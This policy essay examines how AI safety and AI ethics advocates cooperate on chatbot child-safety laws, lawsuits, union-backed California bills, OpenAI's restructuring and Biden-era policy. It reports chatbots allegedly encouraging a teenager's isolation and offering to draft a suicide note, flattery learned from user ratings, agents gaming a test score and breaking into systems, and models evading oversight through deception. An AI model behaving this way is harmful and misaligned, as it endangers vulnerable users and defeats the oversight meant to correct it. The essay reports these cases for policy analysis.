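| Disclosure of bias tests and data workers' conditions | Absent from SB 53 | Ethics |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Law in California (SB 53) | Both, if the state also pursues exaggeration |
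| Public computing cluster | In SB 53, but needs funding | Both |
| Protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger | Law in New York; proposed in Congress | Both |
| Safe harbor for good-faith testing | Proposed | Both |
| Exclusion of contractors from whistleblower protection | Law in California (SB 53) | Neither |
| Redaction of trade secrets from published safety documents | Law in California (SB 53) | Neither |

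## Child safety and companion chatbots as common ground

Safety advocates find allies most easily on the subject of suicides linked to chatbots, though no such death would meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. These suicides involve either companion chatbots, which play a friend, lover or therapist, or general-purpose chatbots that users came to treat as companions.

### Two families in court

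In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let Garcia proceed with claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling, which matters to anyone who hopes to hold developers liable for what their models do.

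Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at 16. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to the Raines' complaint, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him draft a suicide note. The Raines also accused OpenAI of cutting safety tests short to release its GPT-4o model ahead of a competitor. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

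Cases like these are easier to explain to a legislator than biased software or the risk of human extinction. A rejected job applicant can seldom prove discrimination, and no one can testify from experience about extinction, but the Raines had lost their son and had a written record of his conversations with the chatbot.

The harm companion chatbots do to children also fits both camps' concerns. A safety researcher sees a company racing to release a system it could not fully control, while an ethics researcher sees a company profiting from lonely children. "Stochastic Parrots" warned in 2021 that people readily assume there is a mind behind fluent text.

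### One failure at two scales?

Safety advocates treat the chatbot cases as a small version of what they fear. Whether that is right depends on what went wrong.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions to their answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained to win approval may learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and later explained that the update's training had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery is a nuisance to most adults, but a flattering chatbot may affirm a teenager's despair. Safety researchers study the same failure in more capable systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score in much the same way.

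Chatbots are also hard to steer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. If a company can't keep a chatbot within the company's rules for a few hundred messages, there is some reason to doubt its assurances about an agent that works alone for days.

The resemblance is much weaker for loss of control. Safety researchers worry about systems that resist being shut down, but Character.AI's bots did not resist when the company barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025. The closest parallel is resistance from users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, people who had grown attached to the old one protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Users' dependence can therefore make a chatbot hard to withdraw even if it has no drive to preserve itself, but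 this is a very different problem from a system that evades its developer's control.

Another possible explanation is that the chatbots worked as the company intended. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had designed them to keep children "endlessly engaged." If she is right, the company had not lost control of them, and better alignment techniques would only have made them better at holding a child's attention. The remedy would then be to change what companies are allowed to seek from children, which is closer to the ethics camp's program than to technical safety research.

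The chatbot cases support the claim that present and future harms share causes, in this case crude training targets and haste. But they are only an analogy for a system that escapes its makers' control. The laws show that the two kinds of harm overlap even less in their remedies.

### What the new laws require

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Injured users can sue. Garcia supported the bill, but Common Sense Media dropped its support after late amendments and backed a stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed the day he signed SB 243.

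The federal GUARD Act would go further. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with one other Republican and four Democrats, as the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) shows. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Chatbots would also have to tell users of every age that they are not human and hold no professional credentials. This disclosure requirement fits Emily Bender's view of chatbots at least as well as it fits the safety camp's.

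The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, by 22 votes to 0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Congress as a whole has been less united on protecting children online. The House passed its own package on June 29, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate's versions left the future of federal rules unclear. In August a Senate committee advanced four other proposals, some on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

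States have moved faster. In June, New York's legislature voted unanimously to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

Technology companies have helped write these laws, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found them trying to word the rules to exempt some key products. Her report features Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Gebru's warning about regulatory capture is therefore as relevant to children's chatbots as to frontier models.

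A ban on AI companions for minors does almost nothing about an agent that breaks out of a test environment. But the Future of Privacy Forum also tracks bills that would require risk assessments, independent audits and testing, all of which safety advocates have wanted for frontier models. A state that trains competent auditors for chatbots could later use them for other systems. Safety groups that care about the overlap would do well to focus on those requirements.

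The groups that have taken up the issue came to it by different routes. Encode had already worked on laws against sexual images of children. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advised on Garcia's case, had criticized social media's effect on the young before it turned to AI. The Future of Life Institute had spent a decade on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology before chatbot deaths became news, and its state campaign also covers jobs and health care. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a vocal supporter of the GUARD Act, campaigns against the power of large technology companies and is not an AI safety group. In its statement on the committee vote, it used the language of consumer protection, referring to addiction, suicide and "dangerously designed products."

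### Age checks

To exclude children, a company has to find out which users are adults. As introduced, the GUARD Act would have made companies freeze existing chatbot accounts until users proved their age with government identification or another commercially reasonable method, and check again periodically, according to PolicySoup's *GUARD Act*. An adult might have to show government identification before asking a chatbot about an illness or an abusive husband.

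Checking age with identity documents creates a new record that can be stolen. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which had been submitted to settle disputes about age. Companies can instead estimate age from a face, but that software is less accurate for some groups than others, much as Gebru and Buolamwini found for other facial-analysis software in 2018. A badly drafted child-safety law could therefore lock adults out of ordinary services because of their sex or skin color, adding to the harm that ethics researchers have documented for years.

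Civil liberties and privacy groups criticized the GUARD Act's wording as too broad, as The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* noted. Mullin (2026), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warns legislators against "moral panic." She thinks many of the bills copy measures that already failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

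SB 243 avoids much of this problem because its special duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, but this gives companies little reason to find out. Hawley's bill protects more children by requiring companies to collect more information about everyone, and no drafting will remove that tradeoff entirely. Privacy is one of the AI ethics camp's central concerns, so a safety group that backs strict age checks may win over parents but lose some of the ethics critics it first hoped to reach by offering common cause.

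### Who gets left out

Child safety draws political support that other present harms do not. When President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, he asked for a federal framework that would spare state laws on child safety. In the same order, he singled out and criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state's legislature had postponed a few months earlier.

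The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker sorts the provisions of this year's chatbot bills into about twenty categories, including limits on advertising and on designs that keep users engaged. None concerns discrimination or working conditions, partly because the tracker covers chatbots and not hiring software. But AI can also harm young people through bias. In 2023, Stanford researchers found that programs for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. A ban on companion chatbots would not help a student whose school punished her on such evidence.

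Child-safety laws didn't necessarily take anything away from laws on bias. New York's legislators could vote for both, and a unanimous bill takes little time to debate. The complaint applies better to what safety groups can claim. A group that supports the GUARD Act shows that it cares about a present harm, but it has chosen the harm that is politically easiest to oppose. Helping to defend Colorado's law would have been better evidence of solidarity with the critics of 2023.

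### From chatbots to bioweapons

The Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, was known for pressing Apple to detect images of child sexual abuse in its cloud storage. On November 12, 2026, it sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the AI safety camp's own concerns. It filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court with the consumer group Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team, which includes a lawyer from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

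Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack and other cases of AI agents acting on their own, such as entering an Australian health-care database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these examples involves a child. The plaintiffs then quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Bender and Hanna dismiss the same statements as advertising.

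The law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices in California. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, a harm to a community's health or its use of property. That property includes computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

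The plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had on November 12, and to bar AI from autonomously directing research into more capable AI. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the evidence of control problems is substantial but that this order will be hard to win. Developers may still be able to control a system they don't fully understand, as people do with aircraft and medicines. The break-ins would also better justify an order to secure test environments than a freeze on a whole technology. The companies could add that California has already decided, in SB 53, to regulate frontier development rather than forbid it. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

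Private plaintiffs can use this law only if the practice has cost them money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organization can qualify by showing that it diverted staff time to counter the practice. The four groups therefore say that the threat from advanced AI has diverted resources from other work they had planned. Their claim resembles the distraction charge, but critics blame the people who warn of catastrophe, while the Heat Initiative and its partners blame the companies that might cause one. Proving the claim would also show that advanced AI can draw a child-safety group away from its usual work.

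The November suit is in tension with the parents' cases. The Raines' lawyers have a stronger case if a safer design was available, such as a chatbot that ends the conversation when a teenager describes a plan to kill himself. The November plaintiffs say the companies have "no reliable method" of controlling their systems. The two positions are compatible if both sets of plaintiffs conclude that a company should not release what it can't control, but a defense lawyer can still quote one set against the other.

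*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes how state attorneys general have combined present and future harms in single suits against OpenAI. Florida's James Uthmeier sued in June, accusing the company of harming children by guiding them toward self-harm and addicting them. In September he asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. After his request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued in October over chatbots that allegedly coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties, which address the harm they describe. They also want an order against self-improving models that OpenAI can't ensure are aligned with human values, but that order would not help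 a teenager using ChatGPT today.

The Heat Initiative has reciprocated by doing much more than supporting the same bill. It publicly endorsed a demand that is almost entirely the safety camp's, and it says that doing so took staff time. No safety group had to persuade it that protecting children matters less than preventing bioweapons. But the Heat Initiative was never among the critics who called extinction a fantasy, so its support does not change the original dispute.

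### Are the families being used?

Safety groups have an obvious motive to use bereaved parents to promote another agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues advised the safety community to campaign on children because the subject moves the public more than extinction does. ARI's "Amazing Grace" advertisement invoked a boy's suicide to oppose a draft that kept state rules on offering chatbots to children. It is a very clear example of using a family's loss in this way.

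In other cases, it is less clear who recruited whom than the charge implies. Garcia went to court in October 2024, a year before Hawley introduced the GUARD Act. Parents watched the Judiciary Committee vote on the bill, and Senator Blumenthal publicly thanked them for trying "to take some good from the pain." There is some reason to treat people who sue, testify and lobby under their own names as campaigners who chose their allies. The bill would also do what they want. If it had been law and Character.AI had obeyed it, Sewell Setzer could not have had an AI companion.

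The November suit fails that test. No parent is a plaintiff, and a freeze at the level of November 12 would leave every chatbot that teenagers were using that day on the market. It could even delay a safer replacement if it were also more capable. Nobody has shown that the plaintiffs are exploiting families, and their opening examples suggest that they rely mostly on the hacking to make their case. The risk of exploitation will grow if the case goes badly and the lawyers look for more sympathetic victims.

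Matthew Raine addressed the ranking of present and future harms in his September 2025 testimony to the Senate subcommittee. He said that on the day his son Adam died, Sam Altman had defended releasing AI systems to the public and learning from feedback "while the stakes are relatively low." Raine asked, "Low stakes for who?" The stakes were low only compared with those of more powerful future systems. Safety advocates who value a case like Adam's chiefly as an early warning make the same comparison, and they would need a better answer to Raine's question than Altman had.

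## Unions and creative workers as allies

Unions can put pressure on politicians by withholding endorsements. In 2026 California's unions told Governor Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he had signed seven of them by the end of September. Two years earlier, safety advocates had won support from some of the same unions for SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk.

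### SB 1047 and its supporters

SB 1047 would have made companies that spent at least $100 million training a model test it for dangerous abilities, adopt safeguards, give the attorney general their safety plans and keep a way to shut the model down. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed it 41 to 9 that August (LAist, *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*).

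The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the youth group Encode and Economic Security California Action. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they listed among their supporters the service workers' union SEIU, the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members. The National Organization for Women, which has about 500,000 members, also wrote to Newsom, as did Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women.

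On September 24, more than 125 people in film, television and music published a letter of their own. The Los Angeles Times article *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) lists Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, among the signatories. By the time of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists as supporters.

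### Why performers backed it

SB 1047 gave performers no rights over their faces, voices or work. SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other AI bills that year, most of them about digital replicas, deepfakes and copyright. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, the union had never before campaigned for an AI bill outside its own industry.

SAG-AFTRA argued from its members' experience. People had copied performers' likenesses and put performers into pornography without their consent, so the union wrote that it knew the dangers of AI "all too well." It reasoned from a small harm to a large one, as safety advocates do with chatbots, and its argument has the same gap. Copied likenesses can show a legislator that companies are careless, but not whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

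Others relied on experts. Jason George, an actor on the union's board, compared Geoffrey Hinton to Robert Oppenheimer. NOW cited AI researchers' warnings and added that the harm would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable (*Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*, 2024). Her reasoning is closer to the ethics camp's than to the sponsors'.

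The comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing," a criticism Emily Bender might also have made. But he wanted Newsom to sign the bill because he believed the industry's billionaires were creating real risks. He and the Center for AI Safety agreed in the way Cass Sunstein described, supporting the same law for incompatible reasons.

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047 while a digital replica bill it wanted was still on his desk, so it was using influence it might have needed for that bill. A week before the artists' letter, Newsom visited the union's headquarters and signed two replica bills. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires performers' informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and the other protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died. The artists thanked him and asked him to sign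 SB 1047 too, which they said was "about protecting everyone." They reminded him that they had voted for him, and some had also backed him publicly in a 2021 recall election. According to a person in contact with the signatories, one of them wrote the letter, so safety groups apparently did not write it for them.

Some creative workers supported the safety camp's bill alongside their own. In a letter posted by the voice actors' association NAVA (2024), several organizations urged Newsom to sign both SB 1047, the safety camp's bill, and AB 2013, which requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. He signed AB 2013.

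### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also thought it might create a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

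Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that the danger lies in where companies deploy AI, could have encouraged unions, because it implied that the state should start with uses such as deciding whom to fire. Yet in 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted that use. His stated principle therefore explains only part of what he did. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all written against SB 1047, and their opposition probably explains some of the rest.

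Shortly before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference that he had to separate "demonstrable" risks from "hypothetical" ones because he couldn't solve everything. Some of the celebrities suspected that he had signed the replica bills as "intentional misdirection," so that people would think he had done all they wanted. If so, laws against a present harm gave him cover for rejecting a law against a future one, which reverses the usual distraction charge. But the suspicion rests on one anonymous source, and Newsom may have judged each bill by how hard the industry fought it.

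### Labor's own demands

The following year the Labor Federation and SEIU also supported SB 53, Wiener's weaker replacement. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest labor federation in the United States, launched what it called the first comprehensive labor agenda on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* asks for workers to have a say during research and development, deployment and collective bargaining. The labor news site The Stand (2025) said the labor movement saw possible benefits in the technology "if workers have a say."

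Creative workers mostly want control over the material that companies use to train models, and payment for it. In October 2024 thousands of artists, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, signed a statement calling unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to their livelihoods, as Fortune (2024) reported. Creators have also campaigned for AB 412, a California bill that would make developers tell copyright owners how they have used their work. Action Network's *Artists & Creators Must Have Transparency NOW!* calls this requirement "literally the least" that legislators could do.

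Other unions have focused on automated management. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' phone calls at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, where software scores her empathy. She told Johnson that she struggles with the scoring because she has a hoarse voice. AB 1883, one of the bills Newsom signed in September, bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotional states, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

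The May 2026 version of SB 947, the successor to the vetoed SB 7, would bar employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire anyone (Senate Rules Committee, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relied mainly on software, a human reviewer would have to investigate independently, using evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer could not act on a result that the reviewer failed to corroborate. This is a better form of human oversight than the one the Center for AI Safety endorsed in 2023, because a reviewer who must gather separate evidence cannot simply accept the software's result.

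Protection from displacement is harder to write into law. SB 951, which Newsom also signed, gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and directs the state to study AI's effect on hiring. An earlier draft covered only layoffs caused entirely by AI. Business groups pointed out that New York employers had filed more than 160 mass layoff notices since that state adopted a similar rule in 2025, and had attributed none of them solely to AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) therefore proposed including layoffs caused "in substantial part" by AI. Notice of a layoff does not prevent it, but two narrower laws go further by barring the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and requiring public school employees to be people.

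Unions bargain for AI protections where the law is weak. Actors struck for 118 days in 2023 and won a requirement that studios get performers' consent for digital replicas and pay for their use. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reported that lax federal oversight was pushing other unions to seek safeguards in their contracts. Union leaders criticized the president's plan to override state AI laws and speed up permits for data centers, though his proposal to protect people's likenesses could help performers. In April 2026, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said labor would make AI guardrails a key issue in the midterm elections (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*).

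### What safety groups gave back

Safety groups have done less for the unions' bills than the unions did for SB 1047. Neither the official list of SB 947's supporters in May 2026 nor the list for SB 951 in July includes Encode, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. According to a CalMatters transcript, SB 947's author brought witnesses from the Labor Federation and the Teamsters to a hearing on the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported both bills.

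A group's absence from these lists doesn't prove it was indifferent. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, isn't on them either. Small organizations have to choose which bills to work on, and some may have joined later or helped without registering. But the unions registered their support for SB 1047 even though it was not their issue.

Safety groups have done more in Washington. In 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labor, led a letter with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups urging Congress to pass AI legislation that protects workers from discrimination, surveillance and economic insecurity. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, signed it. FLI added its name after the letter was delivered, according to the Economic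 Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The letter doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, so the safety groups were supporting labor's cause as labor had framed it.

The alliance required few concessions from the safety groups. The signatories endorsed no particular bill and did not ask for artists to be paid, but they asked Congress to make federal law "a floor, not a ceiling," which the safety groups wanted for the sake of their own state laws.

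Shared opposition to preemption has probably helped unions more. SAG-AFTRA was among more than 250 organizations that asked Congress to keep a ban on state AI laws out of a defense bill, according to Demand Progress. The ten-year moratorium that safety groups helped defeat in 2025 would probably have stopped California from enforcing SB 947. The 2026 draft that ARI fought would have left states free to regulate AI at work, but two large unions, AFSCME and the American Federation of Teachers, also opposed it in a letter posted by Check My Ads and signed by the AI Now Institute as well. The teachers' union has also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

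### The alliance over OpenAI

The two sides worked together most closely on a question of charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later controlled a for-profit company. In 2024 OpenAI announced plans to end the nonprofit's control, a change that needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

In April 2025 more than fifty California organizations petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop OpenAI from going for-profit. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* lists the Teamsters' state political council, the UFCW and the United Domestic Workers among them. The groups wanted Bonta to calculate the value of the nonprofit's assets, which they estimated at up to $300 billion, and make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent charities. Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition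 calls on California AG to stop OpenAI from going for-profit* reported that they also accused OpenAI of subverting its mission to advance safe AI.

About two weeks later, a group closer to the safety camp sent both attorneys general a letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025). Its main authors were former OpenAI adviser Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi of Encode and Tyler Whitmer, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. The letter objected to transferring control over artificial general intelligence from a charity to a business. Fortune contrasted this focus with the first coalition's concern for fair market value.

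The two demands could have conflicted. If OpenAI had paid independent charities the full $300 billion for its freedom from nonprofit control, the unions and foundations would have had what they asked for. But the safety advocates would have lost what they most wanted to keep, because the money would not have given those charities the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous system.

OpenAI then said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but neither group knew what this control amounted to. On August 4 they published an open letter together. According to Encode AI (2025), the organizers were the April letter's lead authors, a watchdog called The Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI, the new name of the coalition of unions, foundations and nonprofits. They asked OpenAI seven questions, some about money, such as whether it would keep its caps on investors' profits, and others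 about AGI and the company's founding charter. More than 100 people and groups signed, including Hinton, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus.

This was close to jointly written demands, the fourth step on the scale of reciprocation. The allies had one company to watch and one official who could act, and asking questions let them avoid choosing between the money and the control.

OpenAI completed its restructuring that fall under an agreement with Bonta. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition takes some credit for keeping the nonprofit formally in charge but considers both the mission and the money at risk. In May 2026, after new evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, it asked Bonta to order an independent valuation and to check whether the nonprofit's governance was truly independent. It has also asked him to investigate a contract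 with the chip company Cerebras, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties to semiconductor company*.

### A say in its use or a halt to its construction

Unions that want a say in how employers use AI generally expect employers to use it. The Labor Federation defended SB 947 partly by pointing out that it lets employers keep their software. When its president, Lorena Gonzalez, says workers must control the technology and not be "controlled by it," she mainly means control over what employers do with it. Some safety advocates, by contrast, want nobody to build the most capable systems.

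Max Tegmark of FLI has tried to connect the two aims. Dawn quoted him as saying that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job." If he is right, workers stand to lose more than jobs. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Once a machine can do everything they do, workers lose the power behind every other demand, including the demand for a say. A union that accepts this premise should want to stop superintelligence for labor's own reasons.

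A union that doubts the premise behind a halt to more capable AI models has less to gain from one. According to the unions that supported SB 951, Salesforce laid off 4,000 customer support workers and said AI now did up to half of the company's work. A halt would not bring those jobs back, since existing models were good enough to replace the workers. Members who build data centers might even lose work. Conversely, even if every employer in California obeyed SB 951, OpenAI could still build a system that nobody could control.

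Copyright raises a similar problem. A developer could license every song and novel it uses and still train a model that hacks other companies. Licensing fees might slow development, but the richest companies could best afford them. The fees would also give artists a share in the industry's growth. A screenwriter who might have supported a pause in 2024 has a reason to oppose one after receiving a payment for each new model. Rules on disclosing training data are a better basis for an alliance because both camps can use them.

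Money may also divide the allies. Anton Leicht hopes that AI companies' employees will fund safety groups once they grow rich from their shares. Those shares gain value as businesses buy AI to replace workers, so these donors might be more willing to fund work against bioweapons than a campaign against layoffs. Employees sometimes oppose their employers, and more than 120 at leading AI companies supported SB 1047 although most of those companies opposed it. But that bill would have imposed testing and exposed the companies to lawsuits, whereas limits on automation could reduce their sales. No safety group is known to have abandoned a union bill to please a donor. Safety groups could ease suspicion that they would do so by registering their support if unions bring back the two health-care bills that Newsom vetoed in September.

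## Governments: one range of risks, adopted and then dropped

A government can put present and future harms into one policy on its own, while unions and safety groups can only ask for laws. In the fall of 2023, Biden administration officials did this by starting to treat AI risk as a single range, from bias and fraud to catastrophe. This full-spectrum framing gave both camps something they had asked for, but it lasted less than fifteen months in Washington.

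### What counts as existential

Vice President Kamala Harris gave the clearest account of the framing on November 1, 2023, at the US embassy in London. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which people often call existential threats, and then turned to harms that were already happening. Her examples were an old man thrown off his health-care plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman threatened with explicit deepfakes by an abusive partner, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each of these was not existential for the victim or the family.

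The signatories of Coding Rights' open letter had made much the same argument about the word six months earlier, in reply to Geoffrey Hinton. Harris used the argument to add to the list of dangers without removing any. She said that to define AI safety, governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk," from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. A White House official's background note, archived by The American Presidency Project (2023), put catastrophe at one end of the range and bias, discrimination and misinformation at the other.

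A speech can list harms without ranking them, but new offices and funding suggest an order of priority. Harris announced one new federal body, the US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing AI models. The only sum she mentioned was $200 million in private money from the ten philanthropies for work on present harms.

### The order of October 2023

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the speech. In the purpose clause of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. The order gave over 50 federal entities more than 100 specific tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service analysts Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial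 Intelligence for Congress*. Some of the main ones were:

| Concern | What the order required | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities in the largest models | reports on training, security and the results of safety tests, for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | the companies |
| Discrimination in housing and hiring | guidance on software that screens tenants, and on federal contractors' use of AI in hiring | federal agencies |
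| AI in policing and sentencing | a report on its uses and risks | the attorney general |
| Harm to workers | a set of principles that employers could adopt | the Labor Department |
| Government decisions that affect people's rights or safety | minimum safeguards for agencies that use AI | the White House budget office |

Most of these tasks concerned present harms, but the one new duty on companies concerned future ones. Biden could impose it because the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets a president demand information from companies for national defense. He had no similar power to impose new duties concerning discrimination. Agencies could explain existing civil rights law to the landlords and employers it covered, but only Congress could extend it.

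The order therefore already treated catastrophe as a matter of national security. Its definition of a dangerous model also covered loss of control, by including models that could evade human oversight through deception. But the legal basis was defense, which a later president might want to keep even with no interest in the rest of the order.

### Bletchley and the letter against it

Harris was in London for the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes both present and future harms but treats them very differently.

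Fairness, bias mitigation and privacy appear in one paragraph, in a list of ten matters that the governments called "critically important." The governments welcomed other people's efforts on these matters in "existing fora" but did not say who should do what. They set an agenda for frontier models but nothing comparable for bias. They said they would build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, support an international research network on frontier safety, and develop policies that included openness from developers, ways of measuring dangerous abilities and tools for safety testing.

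This was reasonable for a meeting on frontier models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the hosts called the summit to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely. The reference to existing forums also had some substance, since the Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which Britain, the United States and the EU signed the following September. But the governments committed themselves to new joint work on only one kind of harm, which would have disappointed anyone who read the declaration as a promise to tackle both together.

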